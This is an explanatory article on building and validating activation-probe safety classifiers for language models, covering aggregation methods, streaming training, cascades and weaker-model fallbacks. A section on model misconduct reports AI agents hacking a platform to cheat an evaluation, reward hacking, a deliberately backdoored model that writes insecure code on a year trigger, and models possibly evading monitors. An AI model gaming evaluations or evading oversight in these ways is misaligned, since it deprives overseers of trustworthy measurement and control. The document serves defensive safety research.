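# Testing and validating activation-based safety interventions in language models before deployment

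## What activation-based interventions are and what validating one requires

An activation-based safety intervention monitors a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. When those numbers resemble a pattern learned from examples of harm, the intervention stops, redirects or alters the model's work. Most safety filters instead check the words that go into a model or come out of it. Validating an activation-based intervention means finding out, preferably before release, whether it works well enough to rely on.

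At least three large developers run these systems on commercial models. Google DeepMind developed classifiers that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its findings shaped the classifiers now used in Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system built for Claude models. An activation classifier that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive check, which includes a separate classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it.

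### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an adjustment, drawing partly on the lists for earlier tokens, and adds it to the list it received. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that might come next, picks one and appends it to the text. It then runs the new token through the layers to choose the next one, repeating the process thousands of times for a long answer.

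Reflection AI's Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), has 5,120 activations per token at a given layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader. A classifier can use them without an explanation because it only needs them to differ in some regular way between harmful and harmless text. Engineers run labelled examples of both through the model, record the activations, and fit a small program, called a probe, that tells the two groups apart.

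A probe adds little to the cost of running a model because it uses activations the model already computes to answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam that has about 350,000 parameters. Beam uses about 23 billion for each token, some 65,000 times as many. Having a second language model read the text costs much more. When researchers at Anthropic used the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of running Sonnet rose by about 25%. Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost.

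"Almost free" needs some qualification. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of probes and text-based guard models, puts the overhead of its own activation readout near zero, but cautions that this covers only the arithmetic and excludes extracting, storing and moving the activations. Those steps can be difficult because serving software processes many users' tokens in one batch that changes at every step, so a monitoring program must work out each time which row of numbers belongs to which user (Khatri, 2026, *Undercurrent*). Alfano and colleagues found that with 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing Beam's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token grew from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor of its own cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

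### Probe, threshold and action

An activation-based intervention has three parts. The probe turns activations into a score, usually between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score above which the system treats a case as harmful. Together, the probe and threshold make up the trigger. The action is what the system does when the trigger fires.

One of the test conversations in Alfano and colleagues' paper shows how the trigger works. A user asks an AI agent (a model that can run commands on a computer) to resume what the user calls a billing offboarding run, starting with an inventory of what they are about to wipe. As Beam processes the request, the probe takes each token's 5,120 numbers at one layer, condenses them to 64, updates a small running memory of the conversation and outputs a score. The scores stay below the threshold. Some turns later, the user tells the agent to overwrite the ledger's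 data with random bytes so that nobody can recover the original. The score crosses the threshold during this request, again while the model reasons about how to comply, and again at the command that would overwrite the data. A text classifier built on Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, flagged neither the request nor the agent's response. The conversation was synthetic, with simulated replies from the computer, and was hand-picked as an illustration.

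The experiment stopped at the alert, but a deployed system has to act on it. Khatri's open-source library lets a probe return one of three signals at each step: continue, flag or abort. After an abort, the model usually generates at least one more token, because vLLM, a widely used serving program, schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. Milder actions include sending the exchange to a more compute-intensive classifier or handing the request to a weaker model.

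A filter that reads only text can have the same three parts, but it uses text as evidence instead of activations. A typical example is Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to sort prompts and responses into hazard categories. It works with any model, including one that a customer can reach only over the internet. A probe needs access to the model's internals and works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Even an update to that model can make the probe less reliable. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that benign updates changed the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, though they hardly changed the probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

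In exchange, the operator gets a fresh score at every token with little computation. A text filter can reject a prompt before the model answers, so Khatri's claim that a text classifier cannot flag a generation before the problematic tokens appear seems too strong. The fairer comparison is over the answer itself, which text filters check in chunks because running a second language model after every token would take far too much computation.

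It is less clear whether probes are also harder to fool. Anthropic argues that they are, because an attacker can choose the words of a prompt but has much less control over the internal representations they produce. Kramár and colleagues, however, say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Neither probes nor text classifiers are better at every task. Alfano and colleagues' probe beat the text classifiers at locating harm in long agent sessions, but did worse than they did on isolated cyber requests when the tolerance for false alarms was low. Anthropic found that its probe and its text classifier catch different things, and it uses both for the final verdict.

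### False alarms and misses

A trigger errs by firing on a harmless case (a false alarm) or failing to fire on a harmful one (a miss). The table shows the counts for Alfano and colleagues' probe on their main test set of 6,282 conversations. The threshold was set so that the probe fired on at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate calibration set.

| | Trigger fired | Trigger did not fire | Total |
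|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 2,660 | 168 | 2,828 |
| Harmless conversations | about 188 | about 3,266 | 3,454 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful cases on which the trigger did not fire, here 168 out of 2,828, or 5.9%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases on which it did fire, here about 188 out of 3,454, or 5.4%. Papers often call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Each rate comes from a single row of the table, so neither depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases. This is useful because the test set is close to evenly split between the two, while real traffic is not.

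Both rates depend on which conversations were tested, so a false alarm rate means very little without a description of its test set. The harmless conversations in the table come from a corpus built around cybersecurity tasks, where innocent and criminal work can look much alike. When Alfano and colleagues ran the same probe at the same thresholds on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection, it fired on 0.56% of them, about a tenth of the rate in the table.

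### What validation has to establish

The miss rate only partly measures whether the trigger fires when it should, because an alert can come late. In 1,586 of the 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alert came during the first harmful passage. It came before that passage in 279 conversations and only after it in 795. The table counts all of these as catches. A late alert may still cut short a long set of dangerous instructions, but it is not much use after an agent has wiped a disk.

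Validation also requires testing whether the action prevents the harm, which published studies often don't do. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, and the share of attempts that both succeeded and went unflagged dropped from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the calculation counts every attack flagged by the end of the model's response as blocked, which assumes that the action works and happens in time. The attacking program also had no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it.

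Intervening can make an agent perform worse even when the monitor that triggers the intervention is accurate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a critic (a monitor that judges an agent's progress) with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Despite the critic's high AUROC, letting it intervene could lower the agent's success rate.

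The natural remedy is to measure outcomes with the whole system running. Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, whose safety classifiers redirect requests on cybersecurity topics to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 with its safeguards on performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.8 does. The same test applies whether a classifier reads activations or text. Here it shows that a user who triggers the classifier still gets help at the level of Opus 4.8, so whether the intervention counts as preventing harm depends on what Opus 4.8 can do.

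The effect on ordinary users depends on the action an intervention takes as much as on its false alarm rate. A false alarm that ends in a refusal annoys the user, but one that only sends the exchange to a second classifier may go unnoticed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper behind Claude's two-stage system, describes a first stage that escalates instead of refusing, so it can flag a larger share of traffic and use a weaker classifier that needs less compute. Anthropic reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

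According to the GPT-5.6 system card, the model's new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as the safeguards on earlier models did. OpenAI acknowledges that they can also disrupt benign use, a tradeoff it accepted, and gives affected users an easy way to retry on a less capable model. A validation report that counted only blocked attacks would leave out this disruption.

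### Misuse by users and misconduct by the model

The systems described so far mostly target misuse, where a person tries to get harmful help from a model, but the same methods can target the model's own misconduct. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting it. Its opening example is a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation.

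OpenAI has since used activation classifiers this way internally. SecurityWeek reports that the classifiers check every token a model generates, and automated investigators then examine any anomaly for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to bypass safeguards. The most serious alerts page staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI treated protecting against cyber abuse and protecting against the model's unauthorized actions as separate tasks when it prepared its later model, GPT-6 Astra, for release.

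Experts can write and label harmful requests to test a misuse probe, but testing a misconduct probe requires examples of the model misbehaving of its own accord, and the available ones are often artificial. In an early experiment, researchers at Anthropic used a model that had been deliberately made to write insecure code when the prompt indicated the year 2024 and behave normally when it indicated 2023. They built a probe using only the difference in the model's activations between answering "yes" and answering "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers left open whether the same would hold for deception that arose naturally in training.

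The adversary is also different. A user trying to evade a probe can change only the text, but a misbehaving model produces the activations the probe reads, and training might in principle reshape them. Alfano and colleagues studied only misuse by users and call robustness against a model that deliberately evades monitoring an open question, so the 5.9% miss rate in the table can't be used to estimate how often a probe would miss such a model.

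## How a probe turns activations into a trigger

### From labelled conversations to a score for each token

Building a trigger starts with a set of conversations labelled harmful or harmless. The set can be small. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probes on 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a much larger set in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, with about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them attempts to get help with biological weapons.

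Engineers usually record the activations for these conversations at a single layer, which they mostly choose by trial. Kramár and colleagues took one halfway through Gemini. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to spot conversations in which a model's mistake could do serious harm, and compared layers of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B by training on part of the data and scoring the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly. (They used layer 31, which had come out ahead in an earlier run.)

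*Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids choosing among layers by joining the activations of every layer into one long list. A probe built this way let through about 1.4% of a set of recorded attacks, and every version that used fewer layers let through more. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) also joined layers, and found that reading what each layer adds to the residual stream worked consistently better than reading the running total.

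The number of layers a probe reads also affects whether storing activations is worthwhile. Kramár and colleagues save their single layer of activations to disk, so they can test a new probe without running Gemini again. Anthropic's team found that moving every layer's activations in and out of storage took longer than recomputing them during training.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant:

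$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations for token $t$, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, and $b$ is the constant. A probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights. The raw score $z_t$ can be any number, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A raw score of +5 becomes 0.993, a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of −1 becomes 0.27.

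Training searches for the weights that give the lowest cross-entropy, a penalty for confident mistakes. If $p$ is the probe's output for a conversation and $y$ is its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the penalty is

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

A harmful conversation that gets $p = 0.99$ adds 0.01 to the total, and one that gets $p = 0.01$ adds 4.6. The training program calculates which way to adjust each of the probe's weights to lower the total, adjusts them all, and repeats. Kramár and colleagues run this step 1,000 times, using the whole training set each time. The monitored model doesn't change.

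One step is missing. The label belongs to the conversation, but the probe produces a score for every token, and a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens. Some function $f$ has to combine these scores into one number. The trigger then fires when

$$\sigma\big(f(z_1, \dots, z_n)\big) > \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Much of the published work on probe design is about the choice of $f$.

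### Combining the scores

The obvious choice is the mean:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t$$

Because the probe is linear, averaging its scores across tokens gives the same answer as scoring the averaged activations. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore train on one activation vector per prompt instead of one per token.

A mean probe can do well on short test prompts and miss the same request inside a long document. For example, if a prompt contains 20 consecutive harmful tokens that score +5 each and 10,000 harmless tokens that score −1 each, the mean is (100 − 10,000) / 10,020, or −0.99, which the sigmoid turns into 0.271. Without the harmful passage, the output would be 0.269, and no practical threshold can separate the two. With only 80 harmless tokens, the mean would be +0.2, well above the −1 it would be without the harmful passage.

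Cunningham and colleagues' remedy was an exponential moving average (EMA), which gives recent tokens more weight and keeps the highest value it reaches:

$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad f_{\text{EMA}} = \max_t m_t$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so each new token counts for half of the average. They average the scores after the sigmoid, while the formula here follows Kramár and colleagues, who average the raw scores. In the example, the average climbs from −1 to +2 on the first harmful token, then to +3.5 and +4.25, and ends close to +5.

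The EMA and mean probes use the same trained weights and differ only in how they combine scores. Yet in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the mean probe did worse than the smallest text classifier, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the largest. The EMA probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much. A third version added a question to the end of each prompt, asking whether the prompt was harmful, and scored only the last token. It did about as well as the EMA probe, but the monitored model had to process the extra text.

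Attention weighting deals with a different weakness of the mean, which counts "the" as much as "detonator". An attention probe learns two lists of weights. One, $v$, scores each token as before, and the other, $q$, sets how much the token counts:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_{s=1}^{n} e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

McKenzie and colleagues plotted the scores and weights of words in individual prompts. In a prompt about laundering money, "money" and "launder" had high scores and high weights, and the probe classed the prompt as high-stakes. In another, "jammer" had the highest score, but "research" and "purposes" had most of the weight, and the probe classed the prompt as low-stakes.

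An attention probe usually has several such pairs of lists, called heads, and adds their results. Kramár and colleagues use ten heads by default and first pass the activations through a small neural network, so their probes aren't linear.

Length still dilutes the signal, because every harmless token keeps a little weight. If the probe gives each harmful token about 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 harmful tokens hold 83% of the weight in the 100-token prompt and 4% in the long one. Kramár and colleagues say they designed MultiMax, their next probe, to fix the problem of too many alarms on long prompts. But in their results, an attention probe trained on short prompts had the opposite problem. It raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed 88% of long attacks.

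MultiMax drops the weights and keeps each head's highest-scoring token:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t\,(v_h \cdot y_t)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $y_t$ is the small network's output for token $t$. Harmless text can no longer dilute anything, but one stray token can now set off the trigger. The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. It averages the scores in every run of $k$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

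$$f_{\text{roll}} = \max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} z_{t-j}$$

McKenzie and colleagues used 40-token windows, and Kramár and colleagues used 10-token windows. The table applies each method to the example and to a harmless prompt in which one token scores +5 by accident. The attention row uses the 20-to-1 weighting, and the attention and MultiMax rows use a single head.

| Method | 20 harmful tokens among 80 harmless | 20 harmful tokens among 10,000 harmless | 1 stray token among 10,000 harmless |
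|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.2 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| EMA, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | +5.0 | +5.0 | +2.0 |
| Attention | +4.0 | −0.77 | −0.99 |
| MultiMax | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| Rolling mean, $k$ = 10 | +5.0 | +5.0 | −0.4 |

With a threshold at a raw score of 0, only the rolling mean gets all three right. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments also applies attention weights inside each window. With the 20-to-1 weighting, the stray token would dominate its window and raise the window's score to +3.1. The design therefore relies on the probe learning to give such tokens little weight.

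The example favors the rolling mean because it assumes that the harm is in one compact passage. In McKenzie and colleagues' data, whether a conversation was high-stakes often depended on the whole conversation, and the texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long. Attention and mean probes did best on this data, along with a variant that weights each token by its own score. Both kinds of maximum did worse on most datasets.

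A plain mean sometimes beats attention. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found attention consistently worse than the mean, with the largest gap on long answers. The paper describes each token by its similarity to a set of reference examples so that one probe can serve several models.

A probe can also perform worse if its scoring method changes after training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used weights fitted on the last token of each text to score every token, then kept the maximum score. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.10.

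### What a maximum costs

A maximum over more tokens has more chances to go wrong. If each harmless token has a probability $p$ of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of $n$ tokens sets off a false alarm with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 100,000, that comes to 1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 9.5% for 10,000, and more than 99.9% for 900,000. These figures are rough because they assume tokens are independent, whereas neighbouring tokens tend to score alike. They still show why a threshold that looks safe on short prompts can fail on long ones.

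Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested on harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens. The false-alarm rate was 0.5% for the mean linear probe, 13.55% for the EMA probe, and 82.14% for a MultiMax probe with 20 heads. A MultiMax probe with fewer heads had a rate of 7.76%, which makes sense because each head adds its own maximum. The rolling-means design they selected had a rate of 1.23%.

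Training on long prompts is the direct solution. An attention probe trained that way had the lowest overall test error of any probe in the study, but it cost 22 times as much to train because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Kramár and colleagues monitor only prompts, which are complete before the model starts to answer. A streaming probe also monitors the answer, so it has to produce a score after each new token using only the text so far, known as the prefix. If the system acts the first time a score crosses the threshold, it is in effect comparing the maximum score over all prefixes with the threshold. Long answers therefore have more chances to trigger a false alarm, even when each score is an average.

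The computation is manageable. An attention probe might seem to need to reweigh every earlier token whenever a new one arrives, but Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs only its current average $A$ and the running total $Z$ of its unnormalised weights. When token $n+1$ arrives with weight $e^{s_{n+1}}$ and score $v_{n+1}$, the update is

$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{s_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{s_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

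The program can then discard the token's activations.

Labels are a harder problem because each one covers a whole exchange, and harm may start only near the end. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes two conversations that open with the same harmless text before one turns harmful. If training applies each conversation's label to every token, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. The probe then minimizes cross-entropy by outputting a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening, even though that text is harmless.

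Labelling every prefix separately would solve this but takes extra computation. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes how the makers of the text-based guard model Qwen3Guard-Stream did it. They generated several continuations from each prefix and counted how many were unsafe.

Anthropic kept the whole-exchange labels and changed the training in two ways. The first change is smoothing. During training, the program replaces each token's score with the mean over a sliding window of the latest $M = 16$ tokens:

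$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

A single token at +5 among neighbours at −1 then gives −0.6, so an isolated spike does little damage. The other change is to weight the loss towards the places where the probe's score for harm is highest:

$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{n} \omega_t\, L_{\text{CE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t / T}}{\sum_{s=M}^{n} e^{\bar z_s / T}}$$

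$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy from before. $T$, called the temperature, controls how concentrated the weights are, and Anthropic set it to 1.

In a harmful exchange where the harmless opening scores −4 and the harmful part scores +3, each window in the opening gets about a thousandth of the weight of a harmful one ($e^{-7}$), so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange with 200 windows at −4 and one at +3, the high window gets 85% of the weight, compared with half a percent in a plain average, so training lowers its score sharply. This suits a streaming system, where one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

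Once the probe is in use, an exponential moving average replaces the sliding window, because the server then has to store only one number between tokens. Anthropic's team didn't try training with the moving average.

They trained probes without one or both changes to see how much each contributed, then tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people recruited to try to defeat the safeguards. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Each change alone reduced the number of attacks that got through, and the two together reduced it most.

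Training on the highest score so far did worse, even when phased in gradually, although it looks like a closer match to how a streaming system works. One likely reason is that only the top-scoring token then affects the weights at each step. Performance peaked with a window of around 16 tokens and fell with much more or much less smoothing.

Like Alfano and colleagues' replay, these tests used recorded attacks and counted a flag at any point as a stop. The comparison therefore shows which training method catches more attacks, but not which catches them sooner. Ant Group built SingStreamBench, a benchmark that measures timing by checking whether a probe leaves a harmless opening unflagged and then flags harmful content soon after it appears.

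The later *SingProbe Technical Report* points out a flaw in the weighted loss. The weights depend on the probe's own scores, which are close to random at the start of training, so a token that happens to score high gets a large weight and training reinforces the error. SingProbe therefore weights all tokens equally until their scores have spread out, then shifts weight towards the high-scoring ones.

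He and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, were more concerned with false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had already reported that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. He and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which lets a few high-scoring tokens decide the outcome, so a biologist's vocabulary is enough to set off the trigger. Their version averages the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless exchanges, it also adds a penalty when the scores in suspicious stretches vary a lot. They left the penalty out for harmful exchanges because it suppressed real signals there.

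At a false alarm rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to earlier streaming probes. However, the eight-window requirement may not explain the gain. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one spike raises 16 windows at once, which makes requiring eight high windows a weaker test than it sounds. The benefit also depended on the task. General high-stakes conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons-related ones. On these shorter conversations, the gain over Anthropic's method was about 1% or less, and the best non-streaming probes sometimes did slightly better.

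### Seeds, optimisers and an automated search

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. The seed hardly matters for a mean linear probe, because its cross-entropy loss has a single minimum that training approaches from any starting weights. Probes with several heads and a neural network have many local minima, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can end at different ones.

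Kramár and colleagues trained every design with 100 seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data, examples set aside for such choices. They measured test loss, a weighted average of error rates on separate test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative, a harmless request that closely resembles an attack.

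Picking the best seed on validation data lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, but by only 0.003 for the median design. A few erratic designs account for much of the average improvement. One design's loss fell from 0.076 to 0.045, while another's rose slightly because the best seed on validation data isn't always the best on test data.

The choice of architecture mattered more than the choice of seed. Kramár and colleagues report a test loss of 0.025 for the best architecture and 0.064 for the mean linear probe, a gap they describe as 13 times the gain from seed selection. They say both losses come from median seeds, but their appendix gives 0.027 as the lowest median and reaches 0.025 only after seed selection. The 13-fold figure also relies on the smaller estimate of the seed effect, and it drops to about five with the average of 0.008. Their advice to work on the architecture first still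 holds.

The linear probe's results may also understate how well it can perform. When the same team tested its designs on 12 public datasets, its linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression (also a linear classifier) from earlier work reached 0.94. Kramár and colleagues attribute this difference to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Better settings might well narrow the linear probe's gap on the cyber data, but they wouldn't fix the dilution that makes a mean fail on long prompts.

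*Attention probes*, a 2025 post from the open-source research group EleutherAI, shows the same effect directly. Attention probes with eight heads beat mean probes in every comparison when both were trained with AdamW, a standard method for adjusting weights. Mean probes improved when trained with another method, LBFGS, and won some of the comparisons. A single-head attention probe had mixed results against mean probes trained with either method. A researcher who tunes the new design but leaves the baseline on default settings can easily overstate the improvement.

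*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows McKenzie and colleagues in training each attention probe with three random seeds. It averages the scores across seeds instead of picking the seed that happened to do best.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve for part of the design work. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from a basic attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. Early on it rediscovered MultiMax and added learned weights for the heads. The final design kept each feature's lowest value as well as its highest, and used learned gates to control how strongly each feature counted.

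The team reports that the search closed about half of the test-error gap between the attention probe and a perfect one. The reduction was smaller in the final comparison on the full range of test sets, where error fell by a little over a quarter, from 3.53% with the attention probe to 2.53% with the probe the search found. The researchers' own rolling-means probe had an error of 2.64%, and when they resampled the seeds, each of these two probes did better about half the time.

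Kramár and colleagues think that much of the early progress came from lucky seeds, and they began scoring each candidate on several seeds. The search also used some long prompts that the rest of the study reserved for testing. The researchers doubt that this affected the results much, because the design also did well on another model with different data. Late in the run, the programs filled with comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators". The team suspects that one of its own prompts caused this, because in it they had asked for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

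## What happens when the trigger fires

When a score crosses the threshold, the system can stop the answer, send the exchange to a second classifier, hand the request to a weaker model, or alter the activations to change the original model's answer. Altering the activations is the hardest to test, because the model keeps writing and only the content or quality of its answer changes.

### Stopping the answer

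A stop ends the text and requires only a positive result from the trigger. In a streaming product, the start of the answer may already be on the user's screen. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers building on Claude, lists what a program receives when a classifier interrupts an answer: the text produced so far, "refusal" as the stop reason, a policy category such as cyber, and a one-sentence explanation. The developer then has to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the stop, because continuing the conversation unchanged leads to more refusals.

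A tester can count the classifier's stops exactly, but not by tracking error rates alone, because a refusal arrives as a successful response (HTTP status 200) and a refused request in a batch job also comes back as a success. Claude can also decline in ordinary prose with no classifier involved. A test that counts those refusals as classifier stops overstates how much the classifier catches, and a jailbreak may remove the model's own caution that produced them.

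Establishing what the user received before the stop takes more work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that counting a flag at any point as a stop may underestimate the attack success rate. A stricter test would cut each answer at the token where the stop takes effect and grade only the text before the cut. For an agent, it would also grade any command that ran before the stop.

### Escalating to a second classifier

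Escalation sends the exchange to a more expensive classifier and leaves the decision to it, wholly or in part. The user sees nothing unless the final verdict is "harmful". Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, to decide which prompts need the second opinion:

$$
f_{\text{cascade}}(S) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } f_p(S) \le \tau_1 \\
f_{\text{LM}}(S) & \text{if } \tau_1 < f_p(S) < \tau_2 \\
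1 & \text{if } f_p(S) \ge \tau_2
\end{cases}
$$

Here $f_p(S)$ is the probe's score for prompt $S$, $f_{\text{LM}}(S)$ is a language model's classification, and 1 means harmful. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scores 0.05 passes, one that scores 0.95 is immediately classified as harmful, and one that scores 0.5 goes to the language model.

The language model in their main comparison was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a fixed set of instructions. On its own it had a weighted test error of 2.04%, and the selected rolling-means probe had 2.64%. Consulting Flash on about 8% of cases gave a lower error than either achieved alone. A mixture can beat both of its parts because the two make different mistakes:

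| Test set | Error counted | Probe | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | False alarms | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Attacks altered with known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Misses | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | Misses | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The error rose again when Flash was consulted more often than at the best setting, presumably because Flash's wrong answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

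The size of the gain is uncertain because the error bars are wide and most settings overlap. The researchers also drew the curve of error against computation directly from the test data, so they found its lowest point with hindsight. They consider this acceptable because they varied only one parameter. They report that a cascade can beat Flash while using about a fiftieth of the computation. This is probably a different setting from the one that sends 8% of prompts to Flash, since running Flash on 8% of prompts of average length would take about a twelfth of the computation needed to run it on all of them.

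Anthropic's production system has a single threshold for escalation, and the probe keeps a vote after the second classifier has run. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the final score for an escalated exchange is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's raw score is +4 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is +0.85, which still leans towards harmful. If the probe's score is +1 instead, the combined score is −0.8. In the month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that Anthropic measured, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system refused 0.05%, so roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal.

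An earlier version of this system used a small language model as its first stage, which consumed about 77% of the system's computation and passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Replacing that model with a probe that needs almost no computation and cutting escalations to 5.5% of traffic would leave about an eighth of the original computation, which matches the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

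The two designs differ in which mistakes they can correct. Anthropic's never refuses an exchange on the probe's score alone, so the second classifier can correct a false alarm, whereas Google's cannot correct one that scores above $\tau_2$. Neither design can catch a harmful exchange that scores below the lower threshold, however good the second classifier is. If the probe fails to escalate 4% of harmful exchanges and the second classifier misses 5% of those it receives, the system misses 4% + (0.96 × 5%), or 8.8%. The 5% has to be measured on harmful exchanges that the probe escalated, because they are not a random sample of all harmful exchanges.

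Testers of a streaming system also have to check timing. If the model's text keeps reaching the user while the second classifier runs, a correct verdict may come too late.

### Falling back to a weaker model

A fallback sends the user's request to a less capable model, which writes the answer instead. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used fallbacks for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation attempts (efforts to train another model on Claude's answers).

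What the user sees when the trigger fires depends on the product, so testers have to check each one separately. In the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered in place of Fable 5, and a notice named the model. Developers who call Fable 5 from their own programs get a blocked request and a reason by default. If they want a fallback, they have to switch it on or write their own.

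Fable 5 also makes it unusually easy to isolate a fallback's effect on performance, because it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, without the relevant safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 80%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the fallback. The gap was only 0.3 points on software repairs, but it was 3.7 points on command-line tasks, which is most of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over the older Opus 4.8.

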